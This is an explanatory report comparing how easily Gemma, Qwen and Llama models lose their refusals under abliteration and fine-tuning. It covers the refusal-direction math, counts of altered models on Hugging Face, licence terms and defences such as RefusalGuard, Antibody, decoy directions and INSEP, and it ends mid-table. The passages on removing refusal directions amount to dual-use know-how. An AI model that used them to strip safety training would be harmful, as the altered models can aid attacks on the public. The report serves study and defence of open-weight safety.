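### Is it Gemma's architecture?

Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 normalise each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which makes direction-based edits less effective. The normalisation rescales the whole vector to a standard size, then multiplies each of its numbers by a separate learned factor, called a gain. A direction-based edit changes the weights before this step, so the normalisation can bring back part of what the edit removed.

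The example from the explanation of directional ablation shows how this happens. The refusal direction there was r = (0.6, 0.8), and the edited vector was (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. Suppose that the two gains are 1.5 and 0.5, and ignore the overall rescaling. The vector that reaches the residual stream is then

(1.5 × 0.8, 0.5 × (−0.6)) = (1.2, −0.3),

and its dot product with r is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × (−0.3) = 0.48. Some of the refusal signal is back. If both gains were the same, the dot product would still be zero, so the size of the leak depends on how much the gains vary.

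The leak would exist even if Google had never trained the model to refuse anything. So when a direction-based edit leaves more refusals in Gemma than in Qwen, which lacks this step, some of the difference may be unrelated to safety tuning.

Young tested this by rerunning the refined edit with a correction for the leak. The test included the OLMo models because they also normalise their layers' outputs.

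| Model | Residual refusal, refined edit | Change with the correction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 45.2% | −4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40.4% | −19.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 3.6% | −3.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 65.0% | −7.5 |

The correction halved Gemma 4's remaining refusals, from 40.4% to about 20.5%. Qwen3.8 kept 14.0% after the uncorrected edit, so the gap between the two models fell from 26 points to about 6, and that smaller gap could easily be chance. Architecture could therefore account for most of Gemma 4's apparent advantage on this edit.

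But the corrected edit badly damaged Gemma 4. Its average score on five ability tests fell by 21.4 points, mostly because of programming, where it lost 53 points on HumanEval and 34 on MBPP. It also lost 10 points on the instruction-following test. By comparison, the uncorrected edits changed average ability by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across all the models. Part of the drop in refusals might come from this general damage, and the edited model would be of little use to anyone who wanted a capable one.

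The leak explains much less of Gemma 2's resistance. After the corrected edit, Gemma 2 still refused about 41% of the prompts, ten times the rate for Qwen2.5 after the uncorrected edit. OLMo 2 has the same kind of normalisation but lost almost all its refusals even without the correction, so the normalisation alone doesn't make a model hard to abliterate. The gains vary more in the Gemma models than in the OLMo models, which could make the leak larger in Gemma, but the correction should have dealt with that.

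Young corrected only the refined edit, so it is unknown how much the leak contributed to the results of the other two direction-based edits, including the plain edit's complete failure on Gemma 4.

The quality of the estimated direction may matter as well. Young cites reports that the plain method also fails on Gemma 3, because a few unusually large numbers in the activations dominate the averages. One of these reports is a September 2026 blog post that has not been peer reviewed. If they are right, the method removes a direction that has little to do with refusal, which would explain Labonne's experience without any special robustness in Gemma 3's safety tuning. This explanation fits the other generations less well, since both Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 have gains with unusually large values, but the plain edit failed completely only on Gemma 4.

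Earlier results for Gemma 2 are just as mixed. Young mentions two studies in which removing one direction had little effect and another in which it was enough for the 9B model. The Qatar team's results for Gemma 2 9B also conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, probably because the two groups estimated the direction differently.

### Keyword counts and judge models disagree

All the refusal rates so far come from WildGuard. Young also counted refusals by keyword matching, which found more over the full answers, although Young had expected it to find fewer.

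| Models | Keyword count | WildGuard | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 originals | 82.8% | 80.2% | +2.6 |
| 42 altered models | 39.9% | 31.5% | +8.4 |
| 4 models with the corrected edit | 47.0% | 29.9% | +17.1 |
| 8 altered models that others published | 22.9% | 6.4% | +16.5 |

The altered models often answer the request and then add a warning or disclaimer near the end. Keyword matching counts the whole answer as a refusal because the warning contains a phrase from the keyword list. For the eight published models, this method gives a refusal rate of nearly a quarter on harmful requests, compared with about one in sixteen according to WildGuard.

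If the keyword count covers only the first 100 tokens of each answer, as it did in the search, the gap between the two methods' averages across the 42 altered models shrinks to half a point. But the two methods still differ by an average of 7 points on individual models, and either one can be higher.

A more precise way to compare two methods is Cohen's kappa, which measures how often they agree beyond what chance would produce:

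κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of answers on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. For the full answers, kappa between keyword matching and WildGuard was 0.73 on the original models and only 0.39 on the altered ones. WildGuard agreed much better with a second judge model, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, at 0.82.

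Two judge models can agree and still be wrong, because they may make the same mistakes. Young didn't have people label a sample of the answers, and nobody has validated WildGuard on altered models. An earlier study compared several methods with human labels, and WildGuard did better than keyword matching (a kappa of 0.61 versus 0.37), but a kappa of 0.61 still allows many errors.

The choice of method also affects which altered models get tested. The search picks the version with the fewest keyword refusals on the development prompts, but a version that avoids the listed phrases isn't always the one that complies most. For the optimisation-based edit, the development counts and WildGuard's results on the test prompts changed in opposite directions from the older model to the newer one in three of the four larger pairs. A researcher using only the development counts would have been wrong about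 which generation was easier to alter, at least by WildGuard's labels.

A typical disagreement of 7 points is unlikely to reverse the result for Gemma and Qwen, because the average gaps after direction-based edits are much larger, at 24 and 30 points. This disagreement is a bigger problem when comparing different studies, especially as the largest comparison that includes Llama relies on keywords.

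### Where Llama fits in

Young's 2026 study has no Llama model, but some earlier studies cover all three families, mostly with models under 10 billion parameters. Experiments by Teo and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues suggest that Gemma resisted abliteration at most slightly better than Llama and Qwen. None of the three families kept its refusals, as was also the case with harmful fine-tuning.

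Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four abliteration tools on 16 models, including Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen models. It measured refusal rates with one of the tools on only eight of the models, and it identified refusals by matching keywords such as "illegal" and "unethical". Helpful answers can also contain those words, so the study gives little basis for ranking the families.

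The effect of editing on scores in the school maths test GSM8K ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model.

Hadetskyi and colleagues made the broadest comparison, altering 24 open-weight models, including three Gemma 3, six Llama and six Qwen3 models. They work for a security company, Cracken AI, and wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking tests but still refuse other harmful requests, so they estimated each model's refusal direction from cybersecurity prompts. They applied a direction-based edit with the same settings to every model, counted refusals on 360 harmful prompts by keyword matching, and sorted the models into three classes by how far refusals fell. The table groups the models by size because the families come in different sizes.

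| Parameters | Gemma 3 | Llama | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B to 3B | 1B: high | 3.2 1B and 3B: high | 0.6B: partial |
| 8B | – | 3.1 8B: high | 8B: high |
| 12B to 15B | 12B: partial | – | 14B: resistant |
| 27B to 33B | 27B: high | – | 30B and 32B: partial |
| 70B and above | – | 3.3 70B: partial; 4 Scout: resistant; 4 Maverick: partial | 235B: resistant |

"High" means that refusals fell a lot, so here Gemma 3 looks easier to alter than Qwen3. At every size where both families have a model, Gemma's is in the more susceptible class. Gemma and Llama overlap in size only among the smallest models, all of which are highly susceptible. The larger Llama models were less susceptible, but there is no Gemma of that size to compare them with.

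This seems to contradict Labonne, but he compared Gemma 3 with Qwen 2.5, and the table has Qwen3. Both observations could be true if Alibaba's newer models resist abliteration better than its older ones. Young also cites a study in which Qwen3 resisted abliteration in one setup. In Young's own results, Qwen3.8 refused more often than Qwen2.5 after the refined direction-based edit, but slightly less often after the version that removes several directions.

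The classes are also less reliable than they look. Hadetskyi and colleagues put Gemma 3 27B in the most susceptible class and describe its refusals as having collapsed in every subject, but an appendix gives a drop of only about 13 points, compared with about 48 for Gemma 3 1B. The text also describes a collapse for Llama 4 Maverick, while the table lists it as only partially susceptible. Qwen3 varies as widely as Gemma 3, from a drop of 38.9 points for the 8B model to 1.4 points for the 14B. Because models within a family differ this much, a family average depends heavily on which sizes the researchers tested.

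A small drop can also have causes other than robust safety tuning. The smallest Qwen3 model was not very safe to begin with, so it had fewer refusals to lose. The researchers used the same settings for every model, so a model that needed different ones would appear resistant. They point out that other tools can alter a large Mistral model whose refusals didn't fall at all in their test. Their edit also targeted refusals about cybersecurity, so a model could keep its other refusals.

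Hadetskyi and colleagues found that the method of safety training predicted susceptibility to abliteration better than any other factor they examined. Models trained by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, lost the most refusals, with a median drop of about 30 points. The Qwen3 models, trained with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, typically lost 5 to 8 points.

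The training method may affect how robust refusals are. But every Qwen3 model in the study used GRPO and no other family did, so GRPO's effect can't be separated from the effects of whatever else Alibaba does differently. Google used one method for all three Gemma 3 models, and their results ranged from about 13 to 48 points, so the training method can't fully explain the differences between models.

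The study also reports almost no loss of ability after editing. The largest drop on MMLU was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a multiple-choice test like MMLU can miss much of the damage. In Young's test, the corrected edit lowered Gemma 4's score by about 10 points on a harder version of MMLU and 53 on one of the coding tests.

### What nobody has measured

No study in this group tests Labonne's comparison of Gemma 3 with Qwen 2.5. Young included Qwen 2.5 but no Gemma 3 model, and Hadetskyi and colleagues included Gemma 3 but not Qwen 2.5. Labonne's remark remains plausible for direction-based edits, since Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 both kept more refusals than the Qwen models after such edits, but that evidence comes from the generations before and after Gemma 3.

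There is less evidence for comparing Gemma with Llama. None of these comparisons applies the same edits to Gemma 4 and a Llama model, and none applies the optimisation-based edit to any Llama model, although that edit produced the most surprising result for Gemma. Ranking Gemma 4 against Llama would require combining studies with different edits, prompts and ways of counting refusals, any of which can change a result by more than the difference between the families.

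The tests also leave out some ways people use these models. Young collected one answer per prompt, with the models always choosing the most probable next token and their reasoning turned off. Research on other models suggests that models can also refuse within their reasoning. An altered Gemma 4 that refuses 0.6% of harmful requests with reasoning off might refuse more with it on.

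## How far have altered Gemma models spread, and what difference do they make?

In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, investigated the altered models that people share online. The Irish Times published the report under the headline *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*.

In the journalists' tests, an altered version of Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing payment details and produced stories depicting child sexual abuse. The journalists also removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 themselves, using an automated abliteration tool from the code-sharing site GitHub. This took them less than ten minutes and required no specialist hardware. The altered Llama then answered questions about poisons that the original had refused to answer.

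The article doesn't report refusal rates, how many prompts the testers tried, or whether an expert checked the answers. It shows that an altered Gemma 3 will attempt requests of the worst kinds, but not that its answers were correct. The ten minutes are also hard to compare with research, because the journalists probably ran a much shorter search. Young's direction-based searches took a median of 18 minutes on a data-centre processor, for models less than half the size of Llama 3.3.

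The tool's author told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models without refusals since its release in 2025, and that those models had 13 million downloads. Both figures are his own and cover every model family, not just Gemma. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. That is plausible, because a search with his optimisation-based edit took a median of 81 minutes in Young's study, where the edit cut Gemma 4 31B's refusals to 0.6%. But the article doesn't say which size of Gemma 4 he altered or how many refusals remained.

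Google replied that abliteration is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that its open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. GitHub said it bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows source code that someone could use to develop malware, because it has educational value and helps security researchers. Meta declined to comment. A person close to the company said Meta assesses its open models' capabilities before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

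### Counting altered models

The number of people behind the 13 million downloads could be higher or lower than 13 million. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how widely people use open models, automated software tests, bots and repeated downloads inflate the totals, especially for small models. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to many people. Even if all 13 million downloads were of altered Gemma models, they would equal 1.3% of the billion Gemma downloads that Google reported.

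10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives an independent count of altered models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open-weight models. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, people published 3,471 original altered models there and 8,164 compressed copies of altered models, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the tool author's. 10a Labs reports about 338 new originals per month after the tool's release, slightly over half of them made with it. That means roughly 800 made with the tool by early March and, at the same pace, about 1,200 by May, a third of what he claims. He may have also counted compressed copies, or models that the company's keyword search missed.

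10a Labs traced 57% of the altered models to Western companies' models and 38% to Chinese ones. Gemma made up 17% of the Western group, or roughly 10% of all the altered models (0.57 × 0.17).

| Family | Share within its group | Rough share of all altered models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80% of Chinese-origin | 30% |
| Llama | 52% of Western-origin | 30% |
| Gemma | 17% of Western-origin | 10% |
| Mistral | 15% of Western-origin | 9% |

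Altered versions of Llama and Qwen are each about three times as common as altered versions of Gemma. This is weak evidence of which family is easiest to alter, because people also choose models for their popularity and size. Of all the entries, 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 together offered only one model in that range. The count also ended about a month before Google released Gemma 4, so it includes no altered copies of Google's strongest open models.

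An earlier count is consistent with this. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face up to July 2025. Of the 5,294 whose files stated the architecture, 2,820 used Llama's, 1,158 used Mistral's and 553 used Qwen2's. The remaining 763 used other architectures, so all the Gemma generations together made up at most about 14% of the 5,294.

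Their definition of "uncensored" is broad, though, and includes models that never had much safety tuning, such as GPT-J. The most downloaded entry, with 20 million downloads, is Mistral's own pretrained 7B model. The average of 15,461 downloads per model is therefore a poor measure of how often people download deliberately altered copies.

### Fine-tuned or abliterated

Lin and colleagues also sorted the models by how developers made them. They counted 1,620 made by training or fine-tuning, 548 by abliteration, and 744 by merging, which combines the weights of several models. Another 8,647 were compressed versions of existing models. Excluding merges and compressed versions, fine-tuning was about three times as common as abliteration in mid-2025.

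The automated tool changed this within months. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025, but in November it accounted for 132 new originals, 55.5% of that month's total. Its share was still 54% in early 2026. Before the tool's release, people published about 89 new originals a month using all methods combined. The exact share of each method in the newer count is uncertain because 21% of the originals carried no information about the method. These totals also don't show how people altered Gemma in particular.

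Both methods work on the copies that people publish. Lin and colleagues tested 12 randomly chosen models for each method, along with the models they came from, on 55 harmful prompts.

| Method | Answers without a refusal phrase: original | Answers without a refusal phrase: altered | Harmfulness score (1 to 5): altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% | 4.43 |
| Abliteration | 12.5% | 68.0% | 4.32 |

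The increases are 57 and 56 points, and the difference is not meaningful with only 12 models each. Keyword matching may understate compliance here, as it did for Young's altered models.

### Why copies are hard to withdraw

Altered models and their compressed copies mostly come from different accounts. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that published altered originals and 1,011 that published compressed copies, and only 24% of the first group also belonged to the second. Some of the compressing accounts take requests from users. Three of them produced 52% of all the compressed copies.

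One of those three, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed it or why, but argues that such removals change little because other accounts and sites hold the same models. Removing an original has even less effect, since the average original has 2.4 compressed copies. If an account deleted its altered Gemma model, anyone could still use the copies.

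### What Google's terms forbid

For the generations before Gemma 4, Google's terms of use let people distribute modified versions, subject to a separate policy on prohibited uses. Young checked the terms and the policy in November 2026, after altering Gemma 2 27B in five ways. The policy forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters", but the terms don't define a safety filter. The phrase could cover only a separate program that screens a model's inputs and outputs, or it could include refusals that Google trained into the weights. Young concluded that, on a plain reading, removing refusals may break the policy, so he couldn't say that he had permission to share the models. He made all five private on 9 November.

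Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence does not restrict how the model is used. People who share a modified version mainly have to include the licence and state that they changed the files. Young therefore published his altered versions of Gemma 4 31B, adding some use restrictions of his own. This is an odd result if the aim is to limit harm, because he kept the older, weaker model private under its licence terms but could release the stronger one.

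The older terms don't seem to stop other people from publishing altered models. On 8 November, the day before Young withdrew his versions, someone else's abliterated copy of Gemma 2 27B was publicly available on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether Google has ever acted against anyone under this clause.

Breaches of open-model licences are common. Lin and colleagues studied 52 web applications that ran on uncensored open models and found that 25 used models commercially in ways the licences didn't allow.

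### Does willingness add ability?

An altered model can agree to a task and still do it badly. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac David and Arthur Gervais (2026) measured both compliance and quality in three small Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their 60 test prompts consisted of 30 legitimate security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, 10 requests for help with misuse, and 20 tests of general ability.

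The security score in the table runs from 0 to 1. Unsafe compliance is the share of misuse requests that the model answered in procedural language without refusing. All figures are averages over the three models.

| Version | Security tasks refused | Security score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Random direction removed | 11% | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction removed | 11% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
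| Four refusal directions removed | 9% | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0% | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Removing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 3 of 30 answers to 14, but it raised the security score by only 0.04, compared with 0.01 for removing a random direction. In a pilot on fewer prompts, removing the refusal direction lowered the security score of all three models, for example from 0.60 to 0.50 in the 1.5B model. The edit's effect on ability was therefore close to zero, and the study doesn't show whether it was positive or negative.

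The original models refused in only about 15 of their 90 answers to security tasks, so the edit had little room to help. It removed about five of those refusals, which couldn't have raised the score much even if the models had then done all five tasks perfectly. In the fourth row, removing four directions left unsafe compliance unchanged. That is puzzling, but with ten misuse prompts per model it could easily be chance.

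The model fine-tuned on legitimate security tasks scored far higher, at 0.87, though part of the gain may come from learning the format that the scoring rules reward. David and Gervais also gave the models four code-repair tasks with automatic tests. The original model and the model without its refusal direction each passed one, and the fine-tuned model passed two.

*Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for a barrier that was harder to remove. The researchers asked three Qwen coding models to rewrite safe programs to contain a specified, well-known security flaw, so that each pair of programs could be used to train software that detects flaws. The table shows the results before and after abliteration, with ranges where results differed between the two collections of programs.

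| Model | Refused: original | Succeeded: refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | almost never | 25–48% |
| 7B | 5–73% | 89–90% |
| 14B | 100% | 88–97% |

After abliteration, the 14B model went from refusing every request to completing about nine in ten. The 3B model had almost never refused, and it still failed more than half the time. Abliteration gave access to the larger model's existing abilities but didn't add any to the smaller one. The task was easy for a capable coding model, so the study can't show how far these results extend to serious attacks.

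The two studies are consistent, because removing refusals matters most when a model can do a task but normally declines it, and makes almost no difference when the model can't do the task or wouldn't decline it.

Neither study tested Gemma. If the same holds for Gemma, an altered Gemma 4 is more serious than an altered Gemma 1, because the original can do more and the edits in Young's study usually reduced the models' abilities only slightly. Some jailbreaks that don't change the weights reduce ability much more, and Young cites a study in which they cut accuracy by up to 92%.

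There is less evidence on how much altered models help criminals beyond the tools they already had. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Most were for applications, including WormGPT, which was advertised as running on GPT-J, a 2021 model with no safety tuning to remove. Forum advertisements don't show private use, and these predate the automated tool and Gemma 4.

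### Claimed uses and objections

Most uncensored models have little to do with weapons or hacking. Lin and colleagues found general uncensored content listed as a purpose for 5,056 models and sexual role-play for 3,446, against 413 for offensive cybersecurity. 10a Labs looked at 1,643 GitHub applications that use such models and found that 37% were chatbots and 16% were security tools. An AI classifier labelled a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious and the rest ambiguous, but nobody checked its labels against human judgement.

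People most often defend altered models as useful for security testing. A model may refuse to help with an authorised attack on a company's own systems because the request looks the same as a criminal's. Hadetskyi and colleagues gave this reason for their work at Cracken AI. Refusals also make a model's abilities harder to measure, since a failed security test may mean only that the model declined. Young adds that researchers need altered models that stay the same to test defences against. Carleo and colleagues, and David and Gervais, nevertheless withheld their altered models.

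The objection is that these uses don't require removing a model's refusals on every subject. In David and Gervais's experiment, fine-tuning on legitimate security work produced a much better security assistant than removing the refusal direction did, and it complied with far fewer unsafe requests. That approach needs suitable training data, which not every security team has.

In September 2026, a Palo Alto startup began selling access to an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, not of Gemma. According to Gizmodo, the startup advertises that the model does offensive security work and testing of AI agents that other models refuse. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the startup's co-founder wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by reproducing what attackers do. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert,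 compared such models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Security companies disagree about the value of such models, and some prefer to fine-tune existing ones.

Customers reach the model through a browser or an API, so they don't need a powerful computer. Gemma's small size is therefore probably less of an advantage for a business like this than for someone running a model on a laptop. The startup can refuse customers and offers a moderation layer that customers can set up, but SC Media reports that the startup had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

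## Can Gemma be trained to keep its refusals?

Google has to build any lasting protection for Gemma into the weights before release. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove, most of which target either fine-tuning or abliteration. Another approach is to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material, so that it lacks that knowledge when someone removes the refusals.

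Some defences against fine-tuning work only if whoever runs the training cooperates. That is realistic when a company fine-tunes models for its customers, but not when anyone can download the model.

### When the company runs the fine-tuning

In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) fine-tuned five chat models on only ten harmful examples. With ordinary LoRA training, all five lost most of their refusals. The researchers then repeated the experiment with their own method, also called RefusalGuard.

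RefusalGuard begins by estimating a cone of refusal directions in the original model, like the cones that Wollschläger and colleagues found. It freezes the weights and learns small changes to the activations instead. The training minimises

L = L_task + λ‖P(h′ − h)‖²,

where L_task is the usual training loss, h and h′ are an activation before and after the learned change, P keeps only the part of the change that lies along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

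The refusal direction in the earlier example was r = (0.6, 0.8). If training would shift an activation by (1, −2), the part of this shift along r is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1. RefusalGuard penalises this part because it weakens the refusal signal, but not the remainder, (1.6, −1.2), which is at right angles to r. The model can still learn a new task, as long as training shifts its activations mostly in other directions.

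The table gives results on JailbreakBench and school maths after the ten-example training. "Most harmful" is the share of answers with the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness rating.

| Model | Not refused: LoRA | Not refused: RefusalGuard | Most harmful: LoRA | Most harmful: RefusalGuard | Maths: LoRA | Maths: RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.0% | 2.0% | 65% | 12% | 65.6% | 55.2% |
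| Gemma 2 9B | 74.0% | 3.0% | 69% | 25% | 70.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 1.8% | 69% | 23% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.0% | 2.8% | 72% | 27% | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.0% | 1.5% | 70% | 21% | 78.0% | 69.0% |

Without the defence, the three families are almost indistinguishable. With it, refusal looks nearly intact, but the harmfulness ratings are much less encouraging. Gemma 2 9B refused 97% of the requests, yet a quarter of its answers were rated among the most harmful. These results are hard to reconcile, though some answers may contain a refusal and then give the requested help anyway. The defended models did better on both measures, but the benefit is probably smaller than the refusal rates suggest. The defence also lowered maths accuracy by about ten points.

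Asif and Mohammadi Amiri also trained Gemma 2 2B on school maths alone. After training with LoRA, it failed to refuse 39% to 46% of harmful requests, depending on the test set, compared with 5% to 7% after training with RefusalGuard. Qi and colleagues measured a rate of 2.9% for the first-generation Gemma after maths training, but they counted only the most harmful answers, so some of the gap between that figure and the LoRA result comes from scoring.

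Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, consider a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. In their main test, the customer's data contained 800 school maths examples and 200 harmful ones. The table shows how often a moderation model flagged answers to 699 malicious prompts as harmful, and accuracy on the maths.

| Model | Harmful answers: ordinary training | Harmful answers: Antibody | Maths: ordinary training | Maths: Antibody |
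|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.05% | 0.91% | 56.73% | 57.43% |
| Llama 2 7B | 23.94% | 1.24% | 10.90% | 15.07% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 14.54% | 0.62% | 64.66% | 67.30% |

Antibody has two stages. Before offering the model to customers, the company trains it so that harmful examples produce only small corrections to the parameters. During the customer's training, the company then gives each example a weight, based on the score

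s = log(P(the example's answer) / P(a standard refusal)).

Within each batch, an example's weight is proportional to e^s, ignoring a scaling setting. Suppose a batch has one maths problem, where the model assigns the correct answer 100 times the probability of a refusal, and one harmful request, where it assigns a refusal 100 times the probability of the harmful answer. Their weights are in the ratio 100 to 0.01, so the harmful example gets about 0.01% of the total. The model's existing tendency to refuse therefore limits the influence of the training data that would otherwise remove it.

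This worked less well when the customer's data was general instructions instead of maths. Llama 2's harmful answers then fell only from 39.48% to 24.18%.

The weighting works only if a company controls the training, as Nguyen and colleagues assume. Anyone who downloads Gemma can instead use an ordinary training program that treats every example equally. RefusalGuard and Safe LoRA have the same limitation, and with Safe LoRA, about a third of Gemma's answers still contained no refusal phrase. These methods could help a developer adapt Gemma for, say, a medical service without accidentally weakening its refusals.

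Part of Antibody would survive a release of the weights, because the company completes the first stage beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues tested the main component of that stage alone on Llama 2, and it lowered harmful answers from 23.94% to 13.02%. A downloaded model could therefore keep a little under half of Antibody's improvement, at least against this one training run.

### Protection that has to survive a download

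A defence for open weights has to survive training by someone trying to defeat it. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and found two main strategies. One is to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and the other is to let it learn but make its general ability collapse in the process, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

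Tamper-resistant training, known as TAR, tries to stop the learning by rehearsing the attack. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how it works. The developer simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run on a copy of the model and measures whether the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers. The developer then adjusts the original weights, θ, to minimise

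L(attack(θ)) + λ L_retain(θ),

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after the simulated attack and the L_retain term preserves ordinary abilities. After many rounds, the model should be in a state where a real attack of this kind makes little progress.

Kuo and colleagues also describe SEAM, a defence that adjusts the model so that the training updates for harmful answers and those for ordinary tasks point in nearly opposite directions. This is meant to ensure that an attacker who trains the model to give harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

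Zloczower and colleagues tested six defences by continuing the same attack for longer. They used four models, none of them Gemma (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and the Mistral-based Zephyr), and three training strengths, which gave 72 runs on defended models. In all 72, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 at the highest strength, every defended model finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

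Some defences held up better than others. One kept harmfulness low on Zephyr throughout. In several other runs, the model became harmful only as its general ability fell, which is a partial success for the defender. But the overall result agrees with the independent tests that *TamperBench* describes.

According to Zloczower and colleagues, the weakness arises because the developer has to decide in advance how large or how long an attack to prepare for, while the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the published model. A defence can still make an attack slower and more expensive, but that helps less when one patient person can share the modified model.

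### Training against the loss of the refusal direction

Direction-based abliteration depends on a good estimate of the refusal direction. A developer can train the model to refuse even after that direction is removed, or can try to make the estimate less accurate.

Lei Yu and others developed a method called ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction from a model's activations during training and trains the model to refuse harmful requests anyway. According to Young, ReFAT lowered the success rate of direction-removal attacks on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%. Another team removed the direction at random moments during training and reported that attack success fell by about 95%.

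This kind of training presumably makes the model develop another mechanism for refusing, but an attacker may be able to find that one too. Young cites a study in which adversarial safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model moved the refusal signal to an earlier layer, where it remained concentrated in a few directions instead of spreading over more dimensions.

Training a model to give longer refusals is a simpler defense. Ordinary refusals are short and nearly identical, which may be why a single direction captures them so well. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), by Harethah Abu Shairah and others, describes training a model to respond to a harmful request with a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short ethical reason. Of the 10,000 training examples, 5,711 were ordinary instructions that helped the model stay useful.

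| Model with longer refusals | Refused: before abliteration | Refused: after abliteration | MMLU: before | MMLU: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 92.7% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100% | 90.9% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% | 96.7% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

Models with ordinary refusals lost 70 to 80 points in the same test, according to Young. Abliteration also cut the MMLU scores of two of the three defended models by about five points, leaving the attacker with less capable models that still refused. The table includes no Gemma models, though, and the researchers tested only the standard way of estimating the refusal direction.

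### Misleading the attacker's estimate

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), by Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith, proposes planting a false signal. The developer edits some of the model's neurons so that they respond strongly to harmful requests along a direction unrelated to refusal. When an attacker subtracts the averages to find the refusal direction, this decoy dominates the result, so the attacker removes the decoy and leaves the real refusal signal in place.

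Random decoys lowered attack success on Llama-3-8B-Instruct only from 85.1% to 72.3%, but Young reports that optimised decoys lowered the success of an automated abliteration tool from 88.7% to 18%. Muhamed and her colleagues also tried 14 other mechanisms, including rotating the refusal direction to a new position. An attacker can defeat the rotation by measuring the direction again on the defended model, and attacks that did this succeeded 68% of the time.

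Mark Russinovich proposed a defence that, by Young's account, still lets an attacker remove the refusals but makes the model then give false answers to most hazardous requests. A keyword count would rate the attack as a complete success, although the answers would be useless to a criminal who couldn't tell that they were wrong.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to remove the difference that the attacker measures. Their training lowers the quantity

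d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless),

where m is the average position of each group of requests along the refusal direction and v is its variance, a measure of spread. In the two-dimensional example, harmful requests averaged 6.4 along r and harmless ones 1.4. If both variances are 1, d = 5² / 2 = 12.5, and the groups are easy to tell apart. If training brings the averages to within 0.5 of each other, d falls to 0.5² / 2 = 0.125. The subtraction then gives a direction that is mostly noise. Dividing by the variances ensures that the model can't lower d just by shrinking all its activations.

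Erasing the difference could easily erase refusal too, so INSEP adds terms that preserve the original model's refusals, its answers to harmless requests, and its refusals when the answer already begins with a compliant phrase. Refusal must then depend on something other than the direction the attacker removes.

### How the abliteration defences did on Gemma

Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan Chase also ran the broadest comparison that includes a Gemma model. They applied seven defences to eight models and attacked each with four kinds of weight edit and with prefilling, which makes the model continue from a compliant opening. They trained every defence themselves with its published default settings, three times per model.

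Their score multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − harm) × quality × retained ability.

Harm is a classifier's average rating after the attacks. Quality is the lowest of three shares: coherent answers, answers that address the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. Retained ability compares the model's MMLU results with the original model's. A model that answered every prompt with gibberish would do well on harm but badly overall.

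| Defence | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
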